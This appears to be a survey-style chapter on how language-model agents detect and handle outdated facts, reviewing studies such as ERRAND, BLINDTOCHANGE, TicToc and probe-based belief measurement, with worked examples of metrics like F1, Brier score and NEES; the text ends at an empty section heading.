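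In *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling*, Azar, Horvitz and colleagues (2018) also accounted for each page's importance, measured for example by how often users request it. They found a fast way to calculate the best visit rates for many pages, assuming visits come at random times. The crawler divides each page's importance by its change rate and never visits pages whose result is at or below a threshold, which depends on the budget and the other pages.

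In the example with two visits a day and equally important pages, the fast page is exactly at the threshold and gets no visits. If users request the fast page four times as often as the slow page, it should get about 1.3 of the two daily visits.

If a crawler visits each page at a separate rate, many visits can fall due at once, so it needs enough capacity for the busiest moment. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025) point out this problem in *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* and also consider unreliable signals that a page has changed. An agent may get similar hints, such as an email announcing new prices without listing which ones changed.

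A fact's importance to an agent depends on how often the agent uses it and how much harm a mistake about it would do. The agent may therefore need to check an account balance often even though the balance changes often.

An agent often knows when it is about to use a fact, whereas a crawler can't tell when somebody will search for a page. A fact that changes nine times a day may therefore be worth checking just before use, even if it isn't worth checking on a schedule. Five minutes after a check, the recorded value has a 97 percent chance of still being correct.

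### Checks that compete with the work

A crawler's only job is to keep its copies fresh, but an agent that spends a step on checking a fact has one step fewer for its task. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, designed a system that weighs the two against each other. Their agent works through a stream of orders with a briefing of stored facts, all of which were correct at the start. The system decides at each step whether the agent should continue with its orders or make a trip to check a fact:

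1. It collects free evidence. Whenever the agent's ordinary work takes it past something in the briefing, the software compares what the agent sees with the stored value.
2. It updates the probability q that each fact is stale, using the same formula as for the warehouse item, which allows a fact to change back.
3. It values each possible check. It starts with the value of a perfect check, calculated as for the parcel's address, and multiplies this by how often the agent uses the fact and by how long the answer will stay useful, with a reduction that depends on location.
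4. It divides the value by the number of actions the check takes, and compares the result with a price per action. If no check is worth the price, the agent continues with its orders.
5. If a fact has changed, the software stores the new value and keeps the old one in case it returns. It withholds facts that are too doubtful to use, but goes on comparing them with whatever the agent sees.

The agent makes a check only if the check's value per action exceeds a threshold. This threshold rises while the agent is using up its allowance of checks, and falls towards a minimum when it has some to spare. At a threshold of 3, the agent skips a check worth 6 that takes three actions, but makes a check worth 4 that takes one.

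The second step can rank facts differently from a rule based on age or change rate. In the experiment, one group of facts changed at a rate of 0.006 per step and changed back at 0.020. Another group changed at 0.002 and changed back at 0.0025. A hundred steps after it was last confirmed, a fact in the first group has a 21 percent chance of being stale, compared with 16 percent in the second. After 500 steps, the chances are 23 percent in the first group and 40 percent in the second, because facts in the second group take much longer to change back.

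The same rates determine how long an answer stays useful. If the agent stops relying on a fact once q reaches 0.25, a confirmation lasts about 184 steps for the second group. For the first group it never expires, because q levels off at 0.23.

### What ERRAND achieved

Wu and colleagues tested the system with the small model Qwen3-8B in a scripted world of places, paths and characters. The briefing contained 26 facts, such as which paths were open and what an item required. Some changed during the run without announcement. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and the first 300 didn't count.

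Without checks, the agent succeeded in 85.8 percent of steps that relied on a fact that was still true and 6.3 percent of those that relied on a fact that had changed.

The table compares ways of choosing which facts to check when the agent may use at most 6, 12 or 24 actions for checking in every 100 steps. "Most doubtful first" is the eager method, which checks the fact most likely to be stale whenever the limit allows. The last method uses perfect information about which facts are stale to hide them from the agent, but doesn't correct them.

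| Method | Success, limit of 6 | Success, limit of 12 | Success, limit of 24 | Share of uses that relied on a stale fact, limit of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 43.2% |
| Random checks | 55.1% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 18.6% |
| Fixed rota | 58.1% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 17.1% |
| Most doubtful first | 57.8% | 61.9% | 66.2% | 21.9% |
| ERRAND | 65.8% | 71.9% | 71.5% | 12.2% |
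| Hiding stale facts | 53.8% | 53.8% | 53.8% | 3.4% |

The three simpler ways of choosing checks did about equally well. ERRAND did better than they did with a similar number of actions, and with fewer at the highest limit. Hiding the stale facts made errors rare but left the agent without information it needed, so overall success hardly improved.

Without the limit, ERRAND spent only 11.0 percent of steps on checks, because the value of every other check fell below the minimum threshold. The eager method spent 70.7 percent of steps on checks and succeeded 67.4 percent of the time, 4.5 percentage points below ERRAND with a limit of 12.

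These figures cover all steps for which the briefing mattered, including those where the agent avoided using a stale fact. When only the steps where the agent used a stored fact are counted, ERRAND scored 57.8 percent and the eager method 56.0 percent at a limit of 12, a difference that could be due to chance. In a harder version with more orders to out-of-the-way places, ERRAND led by 4.9 points on matched uses of the same facts, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

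One order for a bomb shows how free evidence can help. The required fuse changed from short to long at step 641. The eager method had checked the fuse type at step 503, before the change, and didn't check it again before the delivery failed at step 720. ERRAND had not rated the fuse type worth a trip, but at step 690 the agent went to the same watchtower to check something else and saw the new requirement, so its delivery succeeded at step 722. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and the agent was partly lucky that the other check came in time.

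In tests that removed parts of the system, success fell most, by 13.0 points, when the software no longer weighed confirmations and contradictions properly in its probabilities. It fell by 5.0 points when the software assumed that changes were permanent. It fell by 3.5 points without the price threshold, but with only three runs that drop could be due to chance.

### How far the result extends

ERRAND's formula needs a change rate for each fact. In the main experiment, the system is given the same rates used to simulate the changes. Few real agents would know the rates this exactly.

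A test in a second simulated world, built around software tools, gives some evidence about the effect of assuming the wrong rate of change. The researchers made facts change up to ten times as fast. ERRAND, which was not told the rate, scored between 66.5 and 69.7 percent at every speed, 1.5 to 2.9 points below a version that knew it. A schedule based on published estimates of how long facts last fell from 68.3 to 46.7 percent, below even the eager method's 62.5 percent. It still timed its checks by those estimates, although the facts were now changing much faster.

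The benefit also depended on the language model. With a model half the size, ERRAND's lead over the eager method shrank from 10.0 points to 2.1. A more capable model might therefore benefit more, but it might also detect outdated facts during its ordinary work and need less help. The researchers tested no model larger than Qwen3-8B.

Choosing checks carefully matters less when the agent has the budget for all the useful ones. In a separate simulation without a language model, Wu and colleagues measured how much the order of checks affected success. With a tight budget, good ordering added 2.0 points when the agent came across all the facts during its ordinary work, and 11.0 points when it came across none of them. With a generous budget, ordering made no difference.

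ERRAND also assumes that a check reveals the true value. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) analyses a case where a check may itself have stopped working. Suppose a perfect check would save 10 units on average. An automatic test costs 1 unit and catches 90 percent of errors when it works, but none when it is broken. An independent reviewer costs 4 units and catches 85 percent whether or not the test is broken. The agent should use the test until the probability that it is broken reaches about 39 percent, then switch to the reviewer.

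If the reviewer costs 10, more than the 8.5 it saves, the agent should never use it. It should rely on the test until the probability that it is broken reaches 89 percent, and then stop checking. Anand and Singh tested this kind of rule only on simulated errors, with costs and catch rates they chose.

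## Whether current agents look when they should

ERRAND used separate software to decide when its agent should check a fact. In most agents, the language model has to decide for itself. It must be able to find a fact when asked, notice unprompted that a fact needs checking, and stop when further checks aren't worthwhile. An agent can be good at the first of these and bad at the other two.

### Changes that the user doesn't mention

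The Bayeux Tapestry Museum in Normandy is closed until October 2027. When researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro about the museum's status, it searched the web, found the closure and suggested alternatives. When they asked it to plan five days in Normandy, it recommended the museum as an afternoon stop without checking whether it was open.

*BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) presents a benchmark of paired questions, one direct and one indirect, about a recent death or the end of someone's term of office. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. The direct question asks whether he is alive. The indirect question asks which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword for an anthology on programming languages, and an answer is wrong if it recommends Hoare.

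A model may leave Hoare out of its answer because of his death, or because it would have recommended other people anyway. The researchers therefore asked each model every indirect question three times with web search switched off, and kept the question only if the model recommended the person every time. If the same model omits the person when it can search, the search probably revealed the change, although the results may instead have suggested other names. The filter selects the people a model is most likely to recommend, so the error rates don't apply to recommendations in general.

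Phukan and colleagues tested eight models at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to direct and indirect questions, in that order, when all the models used the same search tool. MiMo-V2.5-Pro gave no final answers to the indirect questions at low effort because it kept searching.

| Model | Deaths, low effort | Deaths, high effort | Office-holders, low effort | Office-holders, high effort |
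|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 / 26.5 | 97.0 / 60.0 | 96.0 / 90.9 | 100 / 91.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5 / 35.5 | 100 / 94.5 | 96.5 / 83.5 | 99.5 / 94.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 / 44.0 | 99.5 / 75.5 | 99.0 / 74.5 | 100 / 83.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 73.5 / 31.0 | 100 / 77.5 | 95.5 / 48.5 | 100 / 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5 / 77.5 | 100 / 84.0 | 92.5 / 91.5 | 100 / 93.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.5 / 78.5 | 100 / 78.5 | 95.0 / 81.5 | 100 / 87.0 |
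| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 93.0 / – | 100 / 78.0 | 99.1 / – | 100 / 92.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 94.5 / 66.5 | 100 / 86.5 | 99.5 / 92.5 | 99.5 / 93.5 |

Six of the models also have a search tool from their own developer, the kind most users would encounter. With these tools, the median drop from direct to indirect questions about deaths was 40.5 percentage points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. For questions about office-holders, it was 18.7 and 15.0 points. The researchers suggest that models check who holds an office more readily because office-holders change routinely.

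### Why the agents missed deaths

The shared search tool logged every search, so the researchers could work out where each wrong answer came from. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort, at least 75 percent of the wrong answers about deaths came from runs in which the model either did not search at all or made only searches that could not have revealed the death.

In one case, Qwen3.7-Max was asked to suggest veteran British artists who were known for drawing landscapes on an iPad and could take on a new commission. It ran four searches, including one for David Hockney's iPad landscapes, and read about his work. It then recommended Hockney as the obvious choice, although he had died on 11 June 2026. When asked directly whether Hockney was alive, the same model at the same effort level answered correctly.

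Some agents did check but still got the answer wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025", found reports of the car-engine builder's birthday celebrations and told the user he was still active. He had died in February 2026. GLM-5.1 found an article announcing the death of the American football player Craig Morton but recommended him anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 found that one Indian chief minister had resigned but relied on an undated government page for another, Mamata Banerjee, who had also left office.

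At low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 68 percent of the indirect questions about deaths. When it ran at least two searches, it answered 79 percent correctly, close to the other models' median of 82 percent. This suggests that its main weakness was in deciding to search rather than in searching, though the questions it chose to research may have been easier.

### Taking elapsed time into account

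People also decide whether to check something by how long ago they last looked. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do the same. Its dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 settings. Each conversation ends with a question that the model can answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again.

Every conversation has three versions that differ only in the time before the last question. In fast-changing settings, such as a stock market, these gaps average 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours. In slow-changing ones, such as an airline's baggage rules, they average 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool in each version. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference, which was for a new call in 1,112 cases and for a direct answer in 1,904.

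A model's score is the average of two percentages: how often it called a tool when people wanted it to, and how often it answered directly when they preferred that. A model that always calls a tool scores (100 + 0) / 2 = 50, the same as one that guesses at random.

Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored just above 55, as expected, since they could not tell how much time had passed. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65. Most models called tools more often when they had timestamps, including when people saw no need for a call. Stating the elapsed time added at most about four points.

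The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar. They may have been treating the number of messages as a sign of how much time had passed. When Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before answering, they mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4 percent of cases.

Training was more effective than timestamps. Cheng and colleagues trained five small models (at most 8 billion parameters each) on people's preferences in 50 of the settings. All five then agreed with people much more often in the other 26 settings. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about today's best agents. The scores measure agreement with people's judgment, not whether the information had changed.

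### Returning after a pause

Suppose a user tells an assistant about a medical check-up booked for 6 May. On 5 June, the user returns to the conversation and asks how to plan the evening. The assistant shouldn't tell them to prepare for the check-up. It also shouldn't assume they attended, because nothing in its records confirms this.

In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 940 responses from five models in invented Chinese-language conversations of this kind. When the user's message didn't give the date and the appointment had passed, four of the models checked a clock in 105 of 112 cases. The researchers could clearly classify 92 of the answers that followed, and 42 of these still treated the appointment as upcoming.

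The models had usually noticed that the date had passed. Su and colleagues examined 346 responses in which the model had the current time and its written reasoning was available. In 116 of them, the reasoning stated that the appointment date had passed, but the final answer still told the user to prepare for the appointment. This may be because the stored notes included a plan to rest "tonight" and continue "tomorrow", and the model applied it to the new evening.

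More explicit information reduced these errors. Putting the current date in the user's message cut outdated answers from 71 to 28 in 118 matched cases. Adding a note that the appointment date had passed cut them from 73 to 0 in 123 cases. Ordinary software can easily compare two dates, so a harness could add such a note automatically.

The note introduced another possible error, which was to assume the appointment had taken place when it might have been missed or moved. A word search found wording that suggested this assumption in 102 of 189 answers. The true number of unjustified assumptions is probably lower, because the search also counted cautious phrasing.

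The models did no better after a longer pause. When the harness supplied the clock reading, they treated the appointment as upcoming in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120 days.

### Six memories and two checks

In StaleWorld, agents with certificates could re-read the facts behind every answer they reused. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studies agents that have more memories than they can check. The agent advises a business and inherits six one-line memories, each linked to a source record. It may open two of these records before deciding.

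One memory contains a warning that a targeted discount drove customers away and must not be used again. This ban was withdrawn in a newer record, which the agent will see if it opens the record behind the warning. A competitor has cut its prices, which makes the discount tempting.

The six models in the main experiment opened the right record in only 20 percent of runs, whereas an agent that chose two records at random would open it a third of the time. When the memory contained a neutral statement instead of the warning, the models opened its record in 67 percent of runs. Earlier work by Nakayashiki suggests this may be because agents tend to check memories that support their existing plan and give less attention to memories that rule out an option.

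When the ban was out of date, the agents still followed it in 116 of 150 runs. They made the decision that the current record supported in all 32 runs where they had opened the right record, but in only 2 of the other 118. Nakayashiki then redirected one of the two checks to the right record, which raised the number of such decisions from 34 to 145 out of 150.

These figures apply only when the ban has been withdrawn. The experiment doesn't measure how often bans like this change, and if they seldom do, using the two checks elsewhere could be reasonable.

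The agents didn't avoid the record altogether, but they gave it a low priority:

| Records the agent may open | Opened the record behind the warning | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

Showing the date of the latest source record beside every memory didn't measurably help. Three of the six sources had newer records, so the agent could tell from the dates that something had changed but not whether it mattered.

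A one-sentence rule telling the agent to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on one of its options worked much better. In a version with three such memories, the rule raised the number of decisions that agreed with the current record from 16 out of 150 to all 150. This was a favourable test because the outdated limit applied to the most tempting option. The rule would be less useful if the outdated memory were, for example, a price.

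### Checking too much

An agent that always searches would do well on a benchmark that penalises missed changes but not needless searches. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) instead penalises every look. In its simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can guess immediately or look inside boxes first, but each look reduces the prize by a known percentage.

Suppose the boxes have a 70, 20 and 10 percent chance of holding the prize, which is worth 1. If each look cuts the prize's remaining value by 20 percent, an agent that first looks in the most likely box can earn 0.75 on average, compared with 0.70 for guessing immediately. If each look cuts it by 40 percent, looking first earns at most 0.54 on average, so the agent should guess immediately.

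Qwen3-8B followed the researchers' reference strategy in 23 of 100 such puzzles when it knew the penalty for looking but not the probabilities. The score was low partly because the strategy uses those probabilities. When the model knew both, it followed the strategy in 94 puzzles, so even a small model can weigh a look against its penalty if it has the numbers. With reasoning switched off, it followed the strategy in only 20 puzzles even when it had the probabilities, so it also needed to reason.

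Real tasks rarely come with such probabilities, so the agent has to estimate them. In a quiz on obscure facts, a search reduced the reward for a correct answer from 1 to between 0.1 and 0.65. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B searched for 97.7 percent of questions, almost regardless of how much searching reduced the reward. It answered 62 percent of them correctly, but its average reward was 0.244. With reasoning on, it searched for 61 percent and answered fewer questions correctly, but its average reward rose to 0.283.

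Ding and colleagues then told the model how likely it was to answer correctly without searching, which raised the average reward to 0.293. The model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points, so they corrected it using questions with known answers, which reduced the difference to 3 points.

Including penalties for actions in the reward didn't always teach an agent to respond to them. In a third task, the agent had to read a data file in an unknown format, and could either test the format first or run its program and see whether it worked. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it always tested first, even when running the program carried a smaller penalty. An agent that also received estimated probabilities for each format changed its approach as the penalties changed, but its average reward was only slightly higher (0.268 compared with 0.259).

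Other training has taught an agent to stop looking sooner. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 2,200 simulated tasks in stock control, delivery routing and negotiation. In a test on a different kind of task, the agent could pay to inspect any of 14 options before choosing one. The original model soon found an option worth 93 but still inspected all 14, which cost 134 in total and left it with a loss of 41. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, and chose the same option for a gain of 66.

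The original model could also check too little. In another task, it started committing its budget after examining four of eight items, while the trained model examined all eight first. Shen and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and the average results were mixed. In tasks where options appeared one at a time and the agent could not go back, training raised the score from 0.350 to 0.767. In tasks with paid inspections, like the one with 14 options, the score rose only from 0.310 to 0.376.

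### Is it enough to tell an agent to verify everything?

Phukan and colleagues expect that adding an instruction such as "Before finalizing your answer, verify the facts it relies on" would help, but they didn't test it. They had already instructed every model, through a shared harness, to search before answering if a fact might have changed since the model was trained. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 still ran no search for 23 percent of the indirect questions about deaths.

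To follow such an instruction, a model has to recognise what its answer assumes. An answer that recommends a speaker assumes, without saying so, that the speaker is alive. Checking every assumption also takes many searches. If an answer names five people and depends on three facts about each, the agent needs 15 checks, plus three more for every replacement.

Even a thorough check would miss some changes. In an example from Phukan and colleagues, a user asks where to go on safari after a drought has driven the animals away from a popular reserve. The agent could confirm that the reserve is open and recommend it without considering whether there had been a drought.

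General reminders have done little in tests. When Cheng and colleagues told models "Be aware of the time elapsed", the models' scores barely changed. Detailed rules with examples helped two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, considerably, but made little difference to most others. The note that an appointment had passed and the rule about memories that state limits were more specific, and they worked well. To write specific prompts like these, the developer has to know in advance which kind of fact is likely to cause trouble. For an agent that recommends people, software could look up every name in a draft answer to see whether the person is still alive.

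### Stronger models and higher effort

Higher effort improves results on the benchmark of deaths and office-holders mainly because models search for the change more often. Across the seven models that Phukan and colleagues compared at both effort settings with the shared search tool, accuracy on indirect questions about deaths rose by an average of 28.1 points. The share of questions that models answered wrongly without running a relevant search fell by 28.9 points. GPT-5.4's accuracy gap between direct and indirect questions shrank from 64 points to 5.5. Kimi K2.6 did not improve, because it already ran relevant searches at low effort.

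A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict whether it will check. Claude Opus 4.7 does well on other search benchmarks, but with the shared tool it had the lowest accuracy on indirect questions about deaths. In one of Nakayashiki's scenarios, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 opened the right record in all 25 runs, while the six models together followed the outdated memory 76 percent of the time.

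A newer version of a model can still do much better. In the conversations that resumed after a pause, DeepSeek-V4-Flash treated the past appointment as upcoming in 20 of the 24 answers it gave after checking the clock. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made this mistake in none of 21.

Higher effort can also lead to more searching than a request needs. Phukan and colleagues gave five models a set of questions about deaths, and GPT-5.4 at high effort ran a median of 16 searches per question, more than any other model. Every question in the benchmark involves a real change, so it doesn't measure how many searches the model would waste when nothing has changed.

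## Measuring how faithfully an agent tracks its environment

The experiments on looking and checking mostly measured what an agent did, such as whether it searched or answered correctly. A more direct test compares the agent's internal model with the gold state, which is the true state of the environment as recorded by a simulator or database. State-tracking fidelity is how closely the two match at each step.

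### Why task success is a poor proxy

Suppose a driver believes a car park closes at ten, when it closes at nine. She leaves at eight and has no trouble. Another driver knows the right closing time, but his car won't start and he gets locked in. Anyone who judged the two by results would wrongly conclude that she was better informed.

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured both how well agents completed tasks and what they knew about their environment. The agents carried out tasks in text adventure games with rooms, keys and locked boxes, then took a quiz about the same rooms. The model that completed the most tasks scored lowest on the quiz.

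| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

The quiz didn't penalise agents for facts they had no chance to observe. If an agent never entered the kitchen, the right answer to a question about the kitchen was that it couldn't know. This is fair to each agent but makes the models harder to compare. An agent that completes few tasks may see less of the game, so "can't know" would be the right answer more often, which may have helped Qwen3-32B.

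Results for a single model are better evidence. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy games and far fewer in the hard ones, but its quiz score stayed fairly stable, so knowing less about the hard games can't explain all of its failures in them.

Some facts are also harder to learn than others. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 62.5 percent of questions about where things were, but only 35.9 percent of those about properties such as whether a box was locked. An agent learns that a box is locked only by trying to open it, and agents seldom tried actions their task didn't require.

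### Tracking the present and predicting the next output

State tracking is also different from predicting what a tool will return. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents language models trained to imitate computer environments and a test, AgentWorldBench. In each of the test's 2,170 cases, a model reads the history of a session and the agent's next action, then writes the output it expects. The sessions cover seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web pages and Android phones. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real output and scores it for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The best model, Qwen-AgentWorld-397B-A17B, scored 58.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3.

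The two skills overlap, since predicting a command's output often requires knowing which folder the session is in. But AgentWorldBench accepts plausible guesses for details the history doesn't reveal, such as the exact version of a program that was already installed. That is reasonable for a simulator. An agent deciding whether its code will run on a particular machine needs the actual version, so a plausible but wrong guess is a tracking error.

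An agent can also track well without predicting well. A bank clerk who can't forecast a customer's balance can still read it off the screen and remember it. *EnvSimBench* (2026) similarly separates prediction from tracking. It tests how well a model can stand in for an environment, and checks each step separately so that earlier tracking errors don't affect the score.

### Asking the agent

To measure fidelity, researchers need to know both the environment's true state and what the agent believes about it. The easiest way to find out the agent's beliefs is to ask it questions such as "Is the door locked, and how sure are you?"

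Asking an agent to describe its situation can change its behaviour. In *ReflAct* (2025), an agent based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B did worse when it had to state its current situation at every step than when it reasoned freely before acting. The drop may be partly due to the lost reasoning, because the agent stated the facts without reflecting on them. In the simulated flats, models also gave slightly worse answers after writing out a map.

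A question can also disturb what it is meant to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied eight models with up to 27 billion parameters, using probes, simple programs trained to read a quantity from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). When they asked a model to rate its own happiness or focus, the question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with an ordinary message at the same point. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as far. The model's rating matched the reading after the question much better than the reading before it.

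Martorell and Bianchi studied emotional states, so the result may not apply to beliefs about doors and files. They also removed each question and answer before the conversation continued. Researchers can do the same with an agent by questioning a copy of the run and then discarding the copy. This keeps the question from affecting the agent's later behaviour, but reading the question could still affect the answer.

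Asking a model what it believes seems to work better if the model is capable. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They asked about every case in 16 ways, including requests for a probability, yes-or-no decisions and bets at stated odds. They tried to explain all of a model's answers about a case with a single number, its degree of belief. For the most capable models, this number ranked held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, and stated probabilities were among the better measures of it. Weaker models were much less consistent. The cases didn't change while the model worked on them, so the study supports asking about a belief but doesn't test how well models keep beliefs up to date.

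### Inferring beliefs from actions

An observer can infer what an agent's internal model contains from the agent's actions, without asking it questions. If a warehouse agent promises same-day delivery, its model presumably lists the item as in stock.

But many beliefs are consistent with the same action. At its original stakes, that agent should promise only if the probability that the item is missing is below 1/11. If it treated the loss from a wrong promise as equal to the gain from a correct one, it would promise at any probability below 1/2. An observer who doesn't know how the agent weighs mistakes can't tell which threshold it is using. Offering the same choice at different stakes, as Smolin and Wilder did with their bets, narrows the range of possible beliefs.

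Agents may also act against what they report. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* studied gpt-oss-20b in a small maze with a key and a locked door. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then moved in that direction. An observer who saw only the moves would conclude that the model thought the way was clear.

The researchers also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned. It switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six of its reports about the current situation were still correct. The goals the researchers inferred from the model's moves predicted new moves only 45 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions.

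### Reading beliefs from activations

To build a probe, researchers record a model's activations at many points where they know the environment's true state, then train the probe to predict a fact about that state from the activations. They test it on new cases. This method doesn't require them to question the model or guess its motives.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared probes with direct questions about hidden facts in three kinds of game. One such fact was an opponent's card in a simplified form of poker. The probe was more accurate than the model's own answer in four of five comparisons.

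A probe can be accurate because it works out the answer itself rather than reading it from the model's activations. To test for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained equally simple programs on the visible game information instead. These programs were nearly as accurate as the probe on an opponent's habits, which can almost be found by counting past moves. They did little better than chance on harder quantities, which means the model had already done most of the computation for those.

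Even so, a fact that a probe can decode may play no part in the model's decision. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three models in a five-by-five maze and a simulated web shop. Their probes decoded how good each available action was, which in the maze meant how far the move would leave the agent from the goal, given the obstacles seen so far. In 34 to 58 percent of maze positions, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The opposite happened in less than 2 percent of positions. In the shop, the probe was right and the model wrong in 40 to 44 percent of cases.

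When Luo and colleagues altered the activations to favour the action the probe indicated, the smallest model's success rate in the maze rose from 14 to 30 percent. The other two models improved from 58 to 64 percent and from 59 to 68 percent. The information the probe read from the activations was therefore good enough to improve decisions, although the models had not fully used it.

These probes recover the value of an action, which is inferred from facts about the environment. A separate probe recovered the agent's whole map of the maze without error in 72 to 80 percent of positions. But the harness wrote that map into every prompt, so the result shows only that the models represented the map they were given, not that they could have kept track of it themselves.

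A probe's accuracy also depends on when researchers use it. In the maze with the key, a probe for whether the agent held the key was correct in every test case before the model reasoned, but in only 89.5 percent of cases afterwards. Probes also require access to a model's activations, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't give outsiders.

For most agents, the practical choice is to question a copy of the agent, discard the copy, and compare its answers with what the original agent does next. If the answers and actions disagree, the observer shouldn't assume that either shows what the agent really believes.

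### Scoring the beliefs

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel upstairs to room 12. The table compares the robot's beliefs with the gold state at one moment. The weights, which add up to 1, show how much each fact matters for the robot's next decision.

| Fact | True? | Robot's probability that it is true | Weight | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lift works | No | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
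| Room 12 is unlocked | Yes | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| The battery will last | Yes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| The kitchen light is on | Yes | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 |
| The printer has paper | Yes | 0.7 | 0 | 0.09 |

The robot favours the correct answer on four of the five facts, so it gets 80 percent of them correct. When the facts are weighted by relevance, its score is only 50 percent because it is wrong about the lift.

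Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, use a stricter formula:

fidelity = 1 − √(sum of weight × error²)

If a wrong fact counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0, the robot's fidelity is 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29. Whatever the formula, researchers should set the weights before they see the results, so that they can't choose weights that make an agent look good.

A plain share of correct facts also rewards an agent for doing nothing. If 4 of 100 facts change, an agent that assumes nothing ever changes is still right about 96 of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, avoid this by scoring only changes. Their software computes exactly how a simulated world develops, and a prediction counts as correct only if it names both the right field and its new value. The score, called F1, is

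F1 = 2 × correct changes / (actual changes + predicted changes)

If four changes occur and an agent predicts five, three of them correctly, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. An agent that predicts no changes scores zero.

Researchers should separately measure how long an agent takes to notice a change. Suppose the lift breaks at step 10, the robot passes an "out of order" sign at step 14, and its probability that the lift works falls below one half at step 16. The total delay is six steps. The robot had no evidence of the fault for the first four steps, then took two more to update its belief after passing the sign. Looking more often would shorten only the first part of the delay. Researchers should also report how many changes an agent never notices, since the average delay for noticed changes leaves out the worst cases.

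An agent could reduce its delay to zero by reporting at every step that everything has changed, but its false-alarm rate would then be high. If the robot tracks four unchanged facts for 100 steps and wrongly marks a fact as changed eight times, its false-alarm rate is 8 in 400, or 2 percent.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of the probabilities themselves. Averaging the last column of the table gives the robot a score of 1.11 / 5 = 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50 percent. A low score requires both knowledge and well-calibrated confidence. An agent that is right about 80 percent of facts scores 0.20 if it claims certainty about all of them, and 0.16 if it gives each answer an 80 percent chance of being right.

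### Testing for overconfidence

Roboticists have a test for an estimator that is more confident than its errors warrant. For a single quantity, the normalised estimation error squared, or NEES, is

NEES = (true value − estimate)² / P

The normalized estimation error squared (NEES) is the squared error of an estimate divided by P, the variance the estimator gives for that error. If that variance is right, NEES averages 1. For several quantities, the formula uses the full covariance matrix instead, and the average should equal the number of quantities. A much higher average means the estimator is overconfident.

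The rover's engineer entered too small an error for its sensor, so the filter gave a standard deviation of about 0.5 metres when the true figure was about 5.6 metres. The filter's NEES would therefore average more than 100.

Even when the variance is right, the NEES for one quantity exceeds 3.8 about one time in twenty, so a single high value is weak evidence that the variance is wrong. If the variance is right, the average over 50 independent runs should lie between about 0.65 and 1.43 in 95 percent of cases.

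NEES misses some faults. When the engineer made the opposite mistake, the filter's stated uncertainty stayed close to the truth, so NEES would average about 0.9, and it would take hundreds of runs to distinguish that from 1. The mistake shows up much sooner in a record of innovations, which doesn't require the gold state.

The same idea works for an agent that gives probabilities. If the agent is right to hold a claim at probability p, the expected squared error is p × (1 − p), or 0.09 at 90 percent. For the robot's five claims, the expected average is 0.16, while the actual Brier score is 0.22. The difference is weak evidence of overconfidence, but one wrong belief among five could easily be bad luck.

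### The world-model collapse experiments

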